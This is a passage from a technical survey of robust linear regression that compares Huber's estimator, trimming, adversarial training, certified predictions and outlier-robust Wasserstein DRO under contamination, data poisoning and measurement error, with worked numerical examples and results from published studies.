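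Most of these methods need little computation. The filter computes one leading direction per round. Huber's objective is convex, and gradient descent on it converges quickly from a good starting point, which Pensia and colleagues obtain by minimising the sum of absolute residuals on the filtered data. The number of rounds that the alternating algorithm for LTS needs grows only with the logarithm of the size of the corruption, so errors a thousand times larger add only about ten rounds. The unknown covariance matrix is a more serious limit. There is evidence that no efficient algorithm in a broad class can do much better than √ε with fewer than about p² records, which is 1,600 records for 40 inputs and a million for 1,000.

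### An adversary who cannot see the data

The ten response outliers do much less damage to Huber's estimate than the ten leverage points, partly because their inputs are ordinary and partly because their errors are unrelated to those inputs. When errors are unrelated to inputs, Huber's estimator can work even if most responses are wrong. In *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm*, d'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer (2021) study an adversary who may corrupt all but a share a of the responses but must choose the errors without seeing the inputs. They show that, for normal inputs, the error of Huber's estimator is of order √(p/(a²n)).

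At the true coefficients, each corrupted record exerts a pull ψ(error)·x. The size of this pull is capped, and its direction is random because the inputs average zero, so the sum of n such pulls grows only like √n. If the estimate moves away from the true coefficients, the sound records pull it back with a force proportional to a·n, which exceeds the combined pull of the corrupted records once n is large enough. With 40 inputs, 100,000 records and 80% of the responses corrupted, the formula gives an error of about 0.1, ignoring constants.

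An adversary who sees the inputs can prevent this cancellation by giving each error the same sign as the first input. All the pulls then point the same way along that input, and their sum grows in proportion to n. More data doesn't help, and no method can be reliable once more than half the records are corrupt.

The first kind of adversary is a reasonable model for a faulty sensor or careless typing, as long as the faults do not depend on the inputs. But someone who poisons a data set deliberately could usually look at it first.

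### Unknown noise levels and heavy tails

*An Easily Tunable Approach to Robust and Sparse High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Sasai and Fujisawa, 2025) gives a way to tune Huber's threshold without knowing the noise level, when only a few of many inputs matter. The analyst starts from a guess that is larger than the mean absolute noise and subtracts pairs of records from each other to eliminate the intercept. The method then alternates between fitting the coefficients by a penalised Huber loss, with a threshold proportional to the current noise estimate, and re-estimating the noise from the absolute residuals. To re-estimate the noise, it splits these residuals into groups, averages each group, and takes the median of the averages, so that a few extreme residuals distort only a few groups.

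As the coefficients improve, the noise estimate falls towards its true value. After enough rounds, the error bound is the same as if the analyst had known the noise level, whatever the starting guess. Corrupted responses contribute an error of order (o/n)√log(n/o) times the noise level, where o is the number of them. The method assumes sound inputs, so the leverage points in the simulation would make it fail unless the analyst filtered first.

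Heavy-tailed noise also gives a few records large residuals, even when every record is genuine. Contamination is a different problem, because an adversary who corrupts a fixed share of the records can keep the estimate away from the truth however many records there are. Under heavy tails, more data always helps, so the question is how fast the estimate improves.

Least squares can still occasionally have a very large error. With n records, p coefficients and noise of standard deviation σ, its error can exceed a value of order σ√(p/(nτ)) with probability τ. Good robust methods reduce this to about σ(√(p/n) + √(log(1/τ)/n)). For 40 inputs, 200 records and τ = 1%, these are 4.5σ and 0.6σ, ignoring constants. Pensia and colleagues also ran their simulation without corruption, with ν = 2 for both inputs and noise, and the largest error of least squares was still about 37. Filtering out ten of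 the 200 records clearly improved both Huber's estimator and LTS, mainly by preventing the rare very bad fits.

Tajdini, Scarlett and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Linear Regression Without a Variance*, settle how fast the error can fall when the noise variance is infinite. They assume that the noise has a finite moment of some order α between 1 and 2, and that the inputs have finite fourth moments. For large enough n, the best possible error is then proportional to

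((p + log(1/δ)) / n)^((α − 1)/α)

where δ is the probability of failure. With a finite variance, four times as many records halve the error. With α = 1.5 it takes eight times as many, and with α = 1.2 it takes 64 times as many.

Their method reaches this rate without knowing α or the scale of the noise. It starts from a fit that minimises absolute residuals and uses one part of the data to choose a cut-off for the residuals. In another part, it sets every residual beyond the cut-off to zero. A regression method designed for finite variance then uses these residuals to estimate the remaining error in the coefficients. The procedure adds this correction and repeats about log n times. It is fast if the inner regression method is fast, which currently requires stronger assumptions about the inputs than the theorem does. The guarantee covers genuine heavy-tailed data but not records that an adversary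 has replaced.

### Adversarial training on the same data

Neither Pensia and colleagues nor You and Liu tested an adversarially trained model, but the simulation makes its likely behaviour fairly clear. In the contaminated data, an entry of an altered input vector has moved by about 10, while a sound input has a standard deviation of 0.58. A radius that suits sound records, perhaps 0.1, is far smaller than that shift. With the squared loss, the corrupted records would keep their full influence, as the wrong reading did in the five-record example, so the ten responses of 200 would distort the fit as they distort least squares, apart from some shrinkage.

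A much larger radius would make the result look better, but only because the model would ignore all the inputs. Under Ribeiro and colleagues' rule for the zero solution, adversarial training with the maximum norm sets every coefficient to zero once δ reaches ‖Xᵀy‖∞/‖y‖₁, the largest absolute entry of Xᵀy divided by the sum of the absolute responses. This threshold is roughly 5 for these data, only half the size of the corruption. The error is then exactly 1, well below that of least squares and also below that of Huber's estimator without filtering.

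Another kind of pessimistic method tried on the yacht data averages only the worst half of the losses. This is equivalent to letting an adversary reweight the records, at most doubling the weight of any one. With the squared loss, the method did slightly worse than the plain average at both contamination levels. With the absolute loss, it did slightly better at 5% and worse at 10%. An adversary who can give more weight to badly fitted records tends to choose the corrupted ones.

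## Corrupted records that do not stand out

In the 40-variable simulation, the corrupted responses were 200 and the noise was almost always below 9, so the corrupted records had large residuals under any fit near the true coefficients. Someone who poisons a data set on purpose can choose more ordinary values. The corrupted records are then much harder to distinguish from clean ones using Huber's estimator or trimming, and in several experiments these methods did worse than no defence.

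### Poisoned models of drug doses, loans and house prices

*Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) was the first systematic study of poisoning in linear regression. It used three data sets: doses of the anticoagulant warfarin for 5,700 patients, interest rates on loans from the platform Lending Club, and sale prices of 1,460 houses. With categories turned into numerical columns, the models had 167, 89 and 275 inputs respectively. The researchers took 1,400 records from each data set, trained on a third of them, and added poisoned records until these made up between 4% and 20% of the training set. The poisoned values had to stay within the normal range of the data.

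The worst attack multiplied the mean squared error on uncorrupted test records by 155.7. With 20% poisoned records in the warfarin data, the dose predicted by a Lasso model changed by at least 139% for half of the patients and by at least 359% for a tenth of them. With 8% poisoned records, it still changed by at least 75% for half of the patients.

Jagielski and colleagues then compared several defences, including Huber's estimator and RANSAC. RANSAC repeatedly fits a model to a random subset of the records and counts how many of the others it fits well, looking for a model that fits most records. On the house prices, poisoning multiplied the error of ridge regression by about 60. Huber's estimator made that error 3.3 times as large again, even with the best of five thresholds. RANSAC reduced the error to 4.7 times that of a model trained on sound data.

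Their own method, TRIM, kept the error within 1% of its level without poisoning on all three data sets, for both ridge regression and the Lasso. It requires the number of sound records, n. Like the alternating algorithm for LTS in the 40-variable simulation, it switches between choosing records and refitting. It starts with a fit to n random records, keeps the n records with the smallest residuals under that fit, refits the model to them, and repeats the last two steps until the loss stops falling.

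The loss never rises and there are only finitely many subsets, so the loop always ends. In the experiments it took a few dozen rounds at most. TRIM is essentially LTS with a penalty on the coefficients, and its loop can stop at a suboptimal solution.

If TRIM finds the subset and fit with the lowest loss, its error on the sound records it keeps is bounded, whatever the poisoned records are. Suppose there are n sound records and p poisoned ones, and let α = p/n. TRIM could choose exactly the n sound records, so the lowest loss is at most L, the loss of an ordinary fit to them. Any subset of n records contains at least n − p sound ones, so the mean squared error on the sound records TRIM keeps is at most L/(1 − α), or 1.25L when α is 20%. The bound does not cover the sound records that TRIM discards, and the fit can be much worse for them.

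### Trimming the wrong records

Suppose ten records all have x = 1. Eight are sound, with responses 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3, so the correct slope is their mean, 2. The other two are corrupted, and both have a response of 3, which is an ordinary value in these data.

Least squares gives a slope of 2.2, and its largest residuals belong to the two responses of 1, which are both uncorrupted. Trimming two records, the correct number, therefore removes them and raises the slope to 2.5. Repeating the trimming changes nothing, because the discarded records now have residuals of 1.5 and all the others 0.5. A better search would not help, because LTS minimizes the sum of squares over the kept records, which is 2 for this solution and 4 for the one that drops the corrupted records. Huber's estimator with a threshold of 1 gives a slope of 2.25, also slightly worse than least squares.

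The corrupted records make up a fifth of the data and lie 1 above the correct slope, so by themselves they shift the least-squares estimate by only 0.2. Trimming more than doubles this error because it removes sound records that were balancing the corrupted ones. TRIM's guarantee still holds, because the mean squared error on the six sound records it keeps is 0.25, below the bound of 0.67. On the two sound records it discards, the squared error is 2.25.

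### Less conspicuous poisoning

In January 2026, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues reported the same problem on real data in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*. They point out that defences which reject extreme values can catch the earlier kind of poisoning, and that a real attacker would want to avoid detection because the defender may discard the whole training set. They tested TRIM, Huber's estimator and SEVER, which removes records that affect the fit in an unusual way. The four data sets covered loans, heart disease, house prices in Boston and the energy use of household appliances, with between 253 and 9,868 training records. The poisoned share ranged from 0% to 45%, and the poisoned records varied in how closely they resembled uncorrupted ones.

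When the poisoned records were least conspicuous, most defences gave a higher test error than an undefended model trained on the same poisoned data. Even when the records were most conspicuous, some defences helped only while the poisoned share was below about 15%. Huber's estimator did poorly on every data set except the appliances data. The defences also failed to protect small neural networks, and on the loan data they generally did worse with these networks than with linear models.

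Two details make the result less bad for these defences. Inconspicuous records also did less damage to the undefended model. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also set the defences to reject 40% of the records regardless of how many were corrupted, so part of the loss probably comes from discarding uncorrupted ones.

But an exact count of the poisoned records doesn't solve the problem. In a synthetic example with one input, they gave TRIM the correct number, and it still began to keep poisoned records once these made up about 24% of the data. They believe that a large poisoned share moves the fit so far that the sound records have errors at least as large as the poisoned ones. Each round of trimming can then make the fit worse.

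TRIM requires the number of poisoned records, which an analyst would rarely know. *Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks* (Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues, 2020) raises this objection and proposes weights that do not depend on that number. The method estimates how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from each record, compares this with the same estimate for the record's neighbours, and gives less weight to records that differ from their surroundings. It reduced the mean squared error by up to 76% compared with undefended ridge regression. But it depends on poisoned records having unusual neighbourhoods, and on real data the scores from this comparison overlapped to some degree between sound and poisoned records.

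Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose BayesClean, which also does not need a preset number of records to reject. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, and rejects records that are too far from the predicted value relative to that uncertainty. When poisoning makes the data fit the line less well, the estimated uncertainty grows and the method accepts records farther from the prediction. BayesClean was competitive with the other defences when the share of poisoned records was low, and better than most of them when it was above 20% to 30%.

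### Label errors that change a decision

Corruption can also be small enough to be hard to see but still have a large effect on how people use the model. In *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data*, Zhang, Amin and Perakis (November 2026) studied regression models whose predictions feed an optimisation step. In their main example, the model predicts the cost of each link in a road grid, and a solver then picks the cheapest route.

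They measure regret, which is the true cost of the chosen route minus the true cost of the best one. Suppose the true costs of two routes are 10 and 12. If a model predicts 3 and 4, it is far off, but the solver still picks the right route and the regret is 0. Predictions of 11.1 and 11 are much closer, but the solver then picks the route that costs 12, so the regret is 2.

Zhang and colleagues compared plain least squares with Huber's estimator, fitted separately for each cost, and with trimming. In each of three rounds, trimming discarded the records with the largest residuals and refitted the model, using the exact share of corrupted records, which the researchers supplied. One kind of corruption added independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to every cost in a corrupted record. The other shifted the record's whole cost vector by a fixed distance of 1.5 in a direction that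 changes the best decision. The table gives the average regret on clean test data.

| Problem and corruption | Share corrupted | Least squares | Huber | Trimming | Least squares on clean data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random linear programs, normal noise | 30% | 0.3564 | 0.2952 | 0.2865 | 0.2785 |
| Shortest path, normal noise | 20% | 0.9600 | 0.9266 | 0.8544 | 0.8257 |
| Shortest path, fixed shift | 40% | 0.8591 | 0.8730 | 0.8977 | 0.8257 |

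(A linear program minimises a weighted sum of variables under linear constraints, and finding the shortest path is a special case.)

Under normal noise, both robust methods reduced the damage. Trimming undid about 90% of it on the random linear programs and 79% on the shortest-path problem, while Huber's estimator undid 79% and 25%, respectively. With the fixed shift, both methods did worse than plain least squares. Trimming had higher regret than plain least squares in 84% of the 50 repetitions, and it more than doubled the damage.

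The size of the errors explains the difference. A four-by-four grid has 24 links, so normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 moves the vector of costs by a distance of about 10. A shift of 1.5 is small compared with that noise. Zhang and colleagues report that trimming then discarded uncorrupted records as often as corrupted ones. This leaves the share of corrupted records about the same, with far fewer records to average over.

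The damage was small in that experiment, where plain least squares had only 4% more regret than a model trained on clean data. In a further test, the shifts were only just large enough to change a decision. No method improved significantly on least squares in that test, but there was almost no damage to repair.

Zhang and colleagues' own method uses an influence function like Hampel's to estimate how each training record affects the decisions on a small set of trusted records, and gives harmful records less weight. With the fixed shift it reached a regret of 0.8509, undoing about a quarter of the damage. On the shortest-path problem with normal noise, trimming was clearly better. The method also needs enough trusted records. In another experiment with 500 training records, it did worse than least squares when it had 5 trusted records, about equally well with 20, and better with 50.

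### What residuals can reveal

Huber's estimator and trimming treat a record according to its residual alone. This works if the current fit is roughly correct and the corrupted records lie further from it than the sound ones. In the ten-record example, the fit was close to the truth, but the corrupted records lay closer to the fit than two of the sound ones did. In the synthetic example with 24% poisoning, the fit had moved too far from the truth. A model of the wrong form can cause the same problem, because sound records then have large residuals wherever the model fits badly.

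Trimming also requires the corruption rate. When corruption is conspicuous, a gap between small and large residuals can indicate how many records to trim, but inconspicuous corruption leaves no such gap. Huber's estimator requires a threshold instead of a rate, but no threshold helps when the corrupted residuals are no larger than the sound ones.

Trusted records may help because they supply information that residuals lack. DUTI, an older method that looks for the records most responsible for errors on a trusted set, also did well in the tests by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, except on the Boston house price data.

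### Does adversarial training help?

Adversarial training does not try to identify corrupted records, so it removes neither clean nor corrupted ones. It pulls the fitted slope towards zero, which helps when corruption has made the slope too large and hurts when corruption has made it too small. In the ten-record example, where the correct slope is 2, least squares gives 2.2 and adversarial training with the squared loss and a radius of 0.1 gives 2.08. If the two corrupted responses were 1 instead of 3, least squares would give 1.8 and adversarial training 1.75, which is further from 2.

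None of these poisoning studies tested adversarial training. The closest evidence concerns penalties on the coefficients, since adversarial training behaves much like the Lasso or ridge regression on many data sets. Jagielski and colleagues' results are discouraging, because the 60-fold increase in error on the house prices was for ridge regression and the changes in warfarin doses were for the Lasso. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also considered a ridge penalty, but when they chose its strength λ by cross-validation on clean data, λ was so low that the model performed almost as if it had no penalty.

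Penalties have done better in studies of classifiers, which predict categories instead of numbers. *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020) compares ways of choosing λ for logistic regression on image data. With a small λ, or one chosen on clean data, poisoning greatly increased the error. When the analyst learned λ again after the poisoning, λ rose with the poisoned share, and the error eventually stopped growing. *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (2021) shows that a single mislabelled point does much less harm to a classifier with a suitable penalty. An earlier study had found classifiers with either kind of penalty very vulnerable, and *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023) attributes this to the study's use of the same λ however much poison the data contained.

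Similarly, an analyst who used adversarial training against poisoning would probably have to choose the radius δ after the poisoning, using validation records that the attacker had not touched. The benefit would still be smaller than for classifiers. A linear classifier without an intercept can shrink its coefficients with little loss of accuracy, because halving them all changes none of its decisions, whereas in regression it halves every prediction.

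### Certified predictions

Another defence limits the damage without trying to recognise bad records. In *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) compute for each prediction how many training records an attacker could insert or delete without pushing that prediction outside a chosen range. They assume nothing about the data's distribution or how the poisoned records look.

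In the simplest version, a fixed rule assigns each record to one of T blocks, and the analyst trains a separate model on each block. The final prediction is the median of the T models' predictions. Inserting or deleting one record affects only one block, so it can change at most one of these predictions. If m of them are at or below an upper limit and T is odd, the median stays below the limit after any

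m − (T + 1)/2

changes. With 101 models, of which 90 are within the limit, an attacker could insert or delete 39 records and the median would still be within it. The same calculation works for a lower limit.

This calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that one altered record can change a block's model arbitrarily. Hammoudeh and Lowd refine it, though only for deletions, by checking how each model would change if any single record were missing. They also let the blocks overlap, which gives stronger guarantees but makes the exact number hard to compute. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) shows that a related problem, computing how robust one prediction is to poisoning aimed at it, is NP-complete even for linear classifiers. No known algorithm solves such problems efficiently in every case, so the paper gives upper and lower bounds instead.

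In Hammoudeh and Lowd's experiments, the guarantees covered only small amounts of poisoning. For house prices in Ames, they guaranteed that half of the test predictions would stay within 15% of the true price if an attacker changed up to 1% of the training records, about 26 of 2,600. A version based on nearest neighbours guaranteed this for 30% of the predictions with up to 4% of the records changed. These shares of changed records are well below the 20% to 45% at which the other defences failed. The method also reduces accuracy when nobody attacks, because each model trains on only part of the data. With the smallest blocks, the share of predictions within the range fell by up to 28% compared with a single model trained on all the data.

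## A small change to every training record

Trimming and filtering work only if some of the training records are sound. Suppose instead that an adversary sees the whole data set and changes every record a little before the analyst fits the model. No sound subset is left to find, and the changes may be too small to show up in the residuals. Lai and Bayraktar (2018), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Robust Estimators*, analysed this adversary for the simplest problem, estimating the centre of N numbers. The adversary may add a change Δxᵢ to each number, within a budget

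(1/N) Σᵢ |Δxᵢ|ᵖ ≤ ηᵖ

Stefansson and colleagues divide a budget among the records by the same rule. At p = 2 the rule limits the root mean square change, and as p goes to infinity it limits the change to each record separately. Their adversary raises the loss of a given fit, whereas the adversary here moves the estimate itself.

Lai and Bayraktar measure the damage by the adversarial influence function of an estimator T:

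AIF(T) = lim as η → 0 of (largest change in T within the budget) / η

Hampel's influence function describes a tiny share of records that may move any distance. The adversarial version describes all the records moving a tiny distance. (*Interpreting Robust Optimization via Adversarial Influence Functions* (2020) uses the same name for something else, the rate at which a fitted model changes as its training radius grows from zero.)

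### The mean against Huber's estimator

The adversary can move the mean by η by shifting every record by η in the same direction. No budget of this form allows a larger shift, so the mean has an adversarial influence of 1 for every p. Lai and Bayraktar prove that no M-estimator of location has a lower adversarial influence.

Huber's estimator does worse at p = 2. Suppose eight of ten records lie within the threshold k of the estimate and two lie beyond it. A small change to either of those two has no effect, because their pull is already at the cap. The adversary therefore uses the whole budget on the other eight and can move each of them by √(10/8)·η, or 1.12η. The estimate moves with them by the same amount. In general, the adversarial influence is 1/√u, where u is the share of records within the threshold.

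The table compares the two measures for normal data with a standard deviation of 1. The last column is the largest absolute value of Hampel's function. If a small share ε of the records moves to the worst possible place, the estimate shifts by about ε times this number.

| Estimator | Adversarial influence (p = 2) | Largest influence of outliers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 1 | Unlimited |
| Huber, k = 1.95 | 1.03 | 2.06 |
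| Huber, k = 1.14 | 1.16 | 1.53 |
| Huber, k = 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.31 |
| Median | Unlimited | 1.25 |

For large N, the entry for the median describes only extremely small budgets. With an odd number of records, the adversary can use the whole budget on the middle one, which gives an influence of √N, but only until that record reaches its neighbour. With η = 0.1 and a large sample, the best attack lifts the 16% of records just above the median to a common value and moves the median by about 0.42, which is still four times as far as the mean would move. Lai and Bayraktar say that their function covers only vanishingly small corruption.

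They then look for the estimator with the lowest adversarial influence among those whose outlier influence stays below a chosen limit. The solution resembles Huber's, with a ψ that rises almost in a straight line through the bulk of the data and is flat in the tails, though the exact shape depends on the distribution. For exponential data with mean 1 above an unknown starting point, a limit of 3 makes ψ flat from 4.8 onwards, and the adversarial influence is 1.008. Tightening the limit to 1.2 raises the adversarial influence to only 1.07. The two kinds of robustness conflict, but at these settings an analyst can gain protection from outliers with only a small increase in adversarial influence.

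The conflict also depends on the adversary being able to concentrate the budget on some of the records. If each record may move by at most η, the mean, the median and Huber's estimator all move by at most η, however large η is. This is because none of them falls when a record rises, and all of them rise by exactly η when every record rises by η. Estimators that ignore distant records can move by more than η. For Welsch's loss with τ = 1 and normal data, the adversarial influence is about 1.5 even with a separate limit on each record, because pushing a distant record further away weakens its pull on the estimate.

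Chao and Dobriban (2023), in *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift*, reach a similar verdict without assuming tiny changes. Their adversary knows the true centre and may shift every observation, with a root mean square shift of at most ε. For n observations in p dimensions with noise of standard deviation σ in each, they prove that the smallest possible worst-case expected squared error is

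(ε + σ√(p/n))²

and that the sample mean attains it for every ε. In one dimension with σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is 0.04 for 100 records and 0.012 for 10,000. It never falls below 0.01. The formula also holds for the prediction error of linear regression with p coefficients when the adversary shifts only the responses, and there the optimal method is ordinary least squares. So if every response may be slightly wrong, and none grossly wrong, an analyst who cares about the worst case has no reason to replace least squares.

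### Changes to the inputs of a regression

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Multivariate Robust Estimation* (Bayraktar and Lai, 2019) extends the analysis to regression, with an adversary who may change both x and y. Bayraktar and Lai simulated 500 records with five inputs and compared least squares with Huber's estimator and two related estimators that also account for unusual inputs. All three robust methods were less sensitive than least squares, the reverse of the ranking for location. Mallows's estimator, which gives less weight to records whose inputs are far from the rest, was the least sensitive.

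Their general formula suggests why. Least squares chooses the slope that makes the products of residual and input sum to zero. Moving the input of a record with residual r by a small amount changes its product by about r times that amount, so the adversary can shift the slope more by changing records with large residuals. Huber's cap limits this effect but, as with location, also lets the adversary concentrate on fewer records.

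Whether Huber's estimator is more or less sensitive than least squares depends on the noise. Suppose there is one input with variance 1, the true slope is 1, and a root mean square limit covers inputs and responses together. For noise with variance σ², the adversarial influence of least squares is proportional to √(σ² + 2), and that of Huber's estimator to √(V + 2/u). V is n times the ordinary sampling variance of Huber's estimator, and for normal noise it is never below σ². With normal noise of standard deviation 1 and k = 1.14, Huber's estimator is about 12% more sensitive than least squares. If a tenth of the records have noise five times as large, it is about 11% less sensitive, so the advantage in Bayraktar and Lai's simulation is not general.

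An attacker with a small budget can still do considerable damage. *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression* (Li, Lai and Cui, 2020) derives the worst single record an attacker can add when the length of the vector (x, y) is limited. With 100 records, an input variance of 1 and a fitted slope of 1, adding a record of length 3 can lower the least-squares slope by 0.10. If the attacker instead spreads the same total length over the existing records, each input and response typically changes by about 0.2, and with a noise standard deviation of 0.5 the slope can fall to 0.63 or rise to 1.55.

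### A bound on the clean loss

Adversarial training offers a guarantee when each recorded input lies within δ of the true one. The true input differs from the recorded one by some Δ with ‖Δ‖ ≤ δ, so for any coefficients

|y − x_trueᵀβ| ≤ |r| + δ‖β‖*

where r is the residual at the recorded input. Squaring both sides and averaging over the records gives the adversarial training loss on the right. The method therefore minimises an upper bound on the loss that the model would have on the clean data. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, prove the corresponding result for classifiers trained on images that an attacker has slightly altered without changing the labels. In their experiments adversarial training recovered much of the lost accuracy. They point out that the bound fails if the training radius is smaller than the attacker's and becomes loose if it is larger.

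We can also compare the fitted model with any other choice of β. A recorded residual exceeds the true one by at most δ‖β‖* in absolute value, so the fitted model's clean loss is at most the average of (|r_true| + 2δ‖β‖*)², computed for that other β. If the data contain no noise, the fitted model's root mean square error on the true inputs is therefore at most 2δ times the dual norm of the true coefficients.

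None of this recovers β*. Suppose the true slope is 1, two records have inputs 1 and −1 and responses 1 and −1, and an attacker changes the inputs to 0.75 and −0.75. Least squares and adversarial training with a radius of 0.25 both give a slope of 1.33. The error on the true inputs is 0.33, which equals the bound. No method could determine the true slope from these records alone, because they could also have come from true inputs of 0.5 and −0.5 and a slope of 2. The fitted slope of 1.33 would have an error of 0.33 in that case too.

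Adversarial training helps more when an attacker exploits many weak inputs. Tao and colleagues give an example of this for classification, which can be adapted to regression. Let the response be 1 or −1 with equal probability. One input equals the response plus normal noise of variance 1, and 100 weak inputs each equal a tenth of the response plus noise with the same distribution. The attacker shifts every weak input by 0.2 in the direction opposite to the response, so that on average each equals minus a tenth of the response.

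| Method, with unlimited data | Mean squared error on clean data |
| --- | --- |
| Least squares, trained on clean records | 0.33 |
| Least squares, trained on altered records | 1.22 |
| Adversarial training on altered records, maximum norm, δ = 0.2 | 0.51 |
| Always predicting zero | 1.00 |

Adversarial training sets all 100 weak coefficients to zero and relies on the strong input. This discards the real information in the weak inputs, so the model cannot match one trained on clean records. Huber's estimator also does worse than predicting zero here, because the attacker altered every record in the same way and none has an unusual residual.

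### Random measurement error

Most errors in inputs come from instruments and are not chosen to mislead the analyst. Suppose the true input has variance 1, the recorded input adds independent normal error of variance 0.25, and the true slope is 1. The error raises the variance of the recorded inputs to 1.25 and leaves their covariance with the response at 1, so the least-squares slope tends to 1/1.25, or 0.8. The slopes from Huber's estimator and LTS also tend to 0.8 if the noise in the response is normal. This is attenuation bias, and *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) stresses that more training data does not remove it. The bias grows with the ratio of the error variance to the variance of the true inputs, and when the two are equal, the fitted slope is half the true one.

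Adversarial training moves the slope further from the true value. With response noise of variance 0.25 and a radius of 0.5, which is one standard deviation of the measurement error, the slope tends to 0.54. The guarantee does not hold at that radius, because about a third of the errors exceed it. A radius of 1.5 would cover 99.7% of the errors, but any radius above 1.12 makes the best slope zero. Adversarial training guards against the worst error in every record at once, which is far too pessimistic when the errors are random and largely cancel.

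Total least squares corrects in the opposite direction. Bertsimas and Copenhaver describe it as an optimistic treatment of the same uncertainty, since it looks for the change to the inputs that makes the data fit best and charges a penalty for the size of the change. With squared errors and one input, the loss of a record is

min over d of (r − dβ)² + τd² = r² · τ/(τ + β²)

The best-case change divides the squared residual by a factor that grows with the slope, so steeper lines are penalized less. The worst-case change adds δ|β| to the absolute residual, which penalizes them more. If τ is the variance of the response noise divided by the variance of the measurement error, here 0.25/0.25 = 1, the total least squares estimate converges to the true slope of 1.

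The correction depends on τ. If the response noise had a variance of 1 and the analyst still used τ = 1, the slope would tend to 1.44, further from the true slope than the least-squares estimate. Total least squares is also very sensitive to gross errors. On the five records with one wrong reading of 12, it gives a slope of 7.9 with τ = 1, while least squares gives 4 and the correct slope is 2.

An analyst who knows the variance of the measurement error can instead subtract it from the variance of the recorded inputs, which gives a slope of 1/(1.25 − 0.25) = 1. The error variance can be estimated by measuring some records twice, because the variance of the difference between two readings is twice the error variance. Another common method shrinks each recorded input towards the average before fitting. In this example, multiplying the inputs by 0.8 would also bring the slope back to 1. But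 *Empirical Bayes shrinkage (mostly) does not correct the measurement error in regression* (2025) finds that shrinkage can be severely biased in settings modelled on real data, and recommends the classical corrections.

Whether to correct the slope depends on how it will be used. The table gives the expected squared error for new records whose inputs are either exact or have the same measurement error as the training data.

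| Method | Slope | Exact new inputs | New inputs with the same error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total least squares, τ = 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Least squares | 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Adversarial training, δ = 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.54 |

Researchers who want to know the effect of the true input, or who will later measure it exactly, need the slope of 1. A clinic that will go on using the same imprecise instrument should keep 0.8, because an extreme reading is partly error and the prediction should discount it. If the clinic buys an instrument with error variance v, the best slope becomes 1/(1 + v), or 0.91 for v = 0.1. The slope of 0.54 is worse than least squares in both columns, and would make sense only if someone were going to tamper with the new inputs as well.

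## Outliers and input perturbations together

A data set can contain small errors in every record and gross errors in a few. In a network of temperature sensors, every reading may be off by a fraction of a degree while some broken sensors report meaningless values. Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, study an adversary that causes both kinds of error. It first moves the records, in both inputs and responses, by an average distance of at most ρ, then replaces a fraction ε of them with arbitrary ones. The analyst sees only the corrupted records, but the fitted model is judged on clean ones by its excess risk, which is its expected loss minus the smallest expected loss that any coefficients could achieve.

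### Why the standard method fails

Standard Wasserstein DRO handles the first step, because its worst-case loss bounds the clean loss as long as the clean distribution lies within the chosen radius. Replaced records can put the clean distribution outside any fixed radius. If a tenth of the records are a distance D from their original values, moving them back takes an average movement of 0.1D, and D has no limit. The analyst can keep the radius small and lose the guarantee, or enlarge it until the penalty outweighs the data.

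The main regression experiment by Nietert and colleagues has this problem by design. The inputs are independent normal variables with variance 1, the true coefficient vector β* has length 1, and the clean responses equal xᵀβ* exactly. The adversary adds 0.1 to every response. In a random tenth of the records, it also multiplies the inputs by a number C and the original response by −C². These records are therefore leverage points and lie close to a plane with coefficients −Cβ*.

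With the absolute loss and Wasserstein order 1, standard Wasserstein DRO minimises the mean absolute residual plus ρ‖(β, −1)‖, the formula that Chen and Paschalidis used. The absolute loss kept the slope at 2 in the five-record example, but the bad record there had an ordinary input. Here, with one input, the sound records pull the slope towards 1 with a force proportional to 0.9, and the corrupted ones pull it towards −C with a force proportional to 0.1C. At C = 100 the second force is much larger, so the fitted slope is about −100 and the excess risk about 81, and both keep growing in size with C.

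Even at C = 8, the value Nietert and colleagues used in their main comparison, restoring the corrupted records would take an average movement of about 6, which is sixty times the budget of 0.1. In the one-input version, a radius of 6 would shrink the slope almost to zero.

### A worst case that can discard records

Nietert and colleagues keep the worst-case calculation but change the set of distributions it covers. The version they can compute works as follows:

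1. Find a rough centre z₀ of the data. For each input and for the response, sort the values, drop the lowest and highest thirds, and average the rest.
2. Allow deletions. A candidate distribution qualifies if one can delete a share ε of the observed data, rescale the remainder, and reach the candidate by moving that remainder an average distance of at most ρ. The distance therefore ignores the ε of the data that would cost most to move.
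3. Limit the spread. The candidate's mean squared distance from z₀ may not exceed σ².
4. Choose the coefficients with the smallest worst-case loss over all the candidates that remain.

The third step is essential because the worst case ranges over every permitted deletion, including those that remove sound records and keep the outliers. In the five-record example, an adversary who could drop one record dropped a sound one and raised the least-squares slope from 4 to 4.5. Suppose we add a spread limit of σ = 1 around the centre (x = 1, y = 2). The wrong reading of 12 is 10 away from the centre, so no candidate can give it a weight above 1%. With ρ = 0 and the squared loss, the slope is 2.1. If the wrong reading were 1002, its largest possible weight would be one in a million and the slope would be 2.001.

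Searching over all candidate distributions looks hopeless, but the problem has a dual form with only a few extra variables. For order 1, the worst-case loss equals

min over λ₁, λ₂ ≥ 0 of λ₁σ² + λ₂ρ + CVaR[ max over ξ of ℓ(ξ) − λ₁‖ξ − z₀‖² − λ₂‖ξ − z‖ ]

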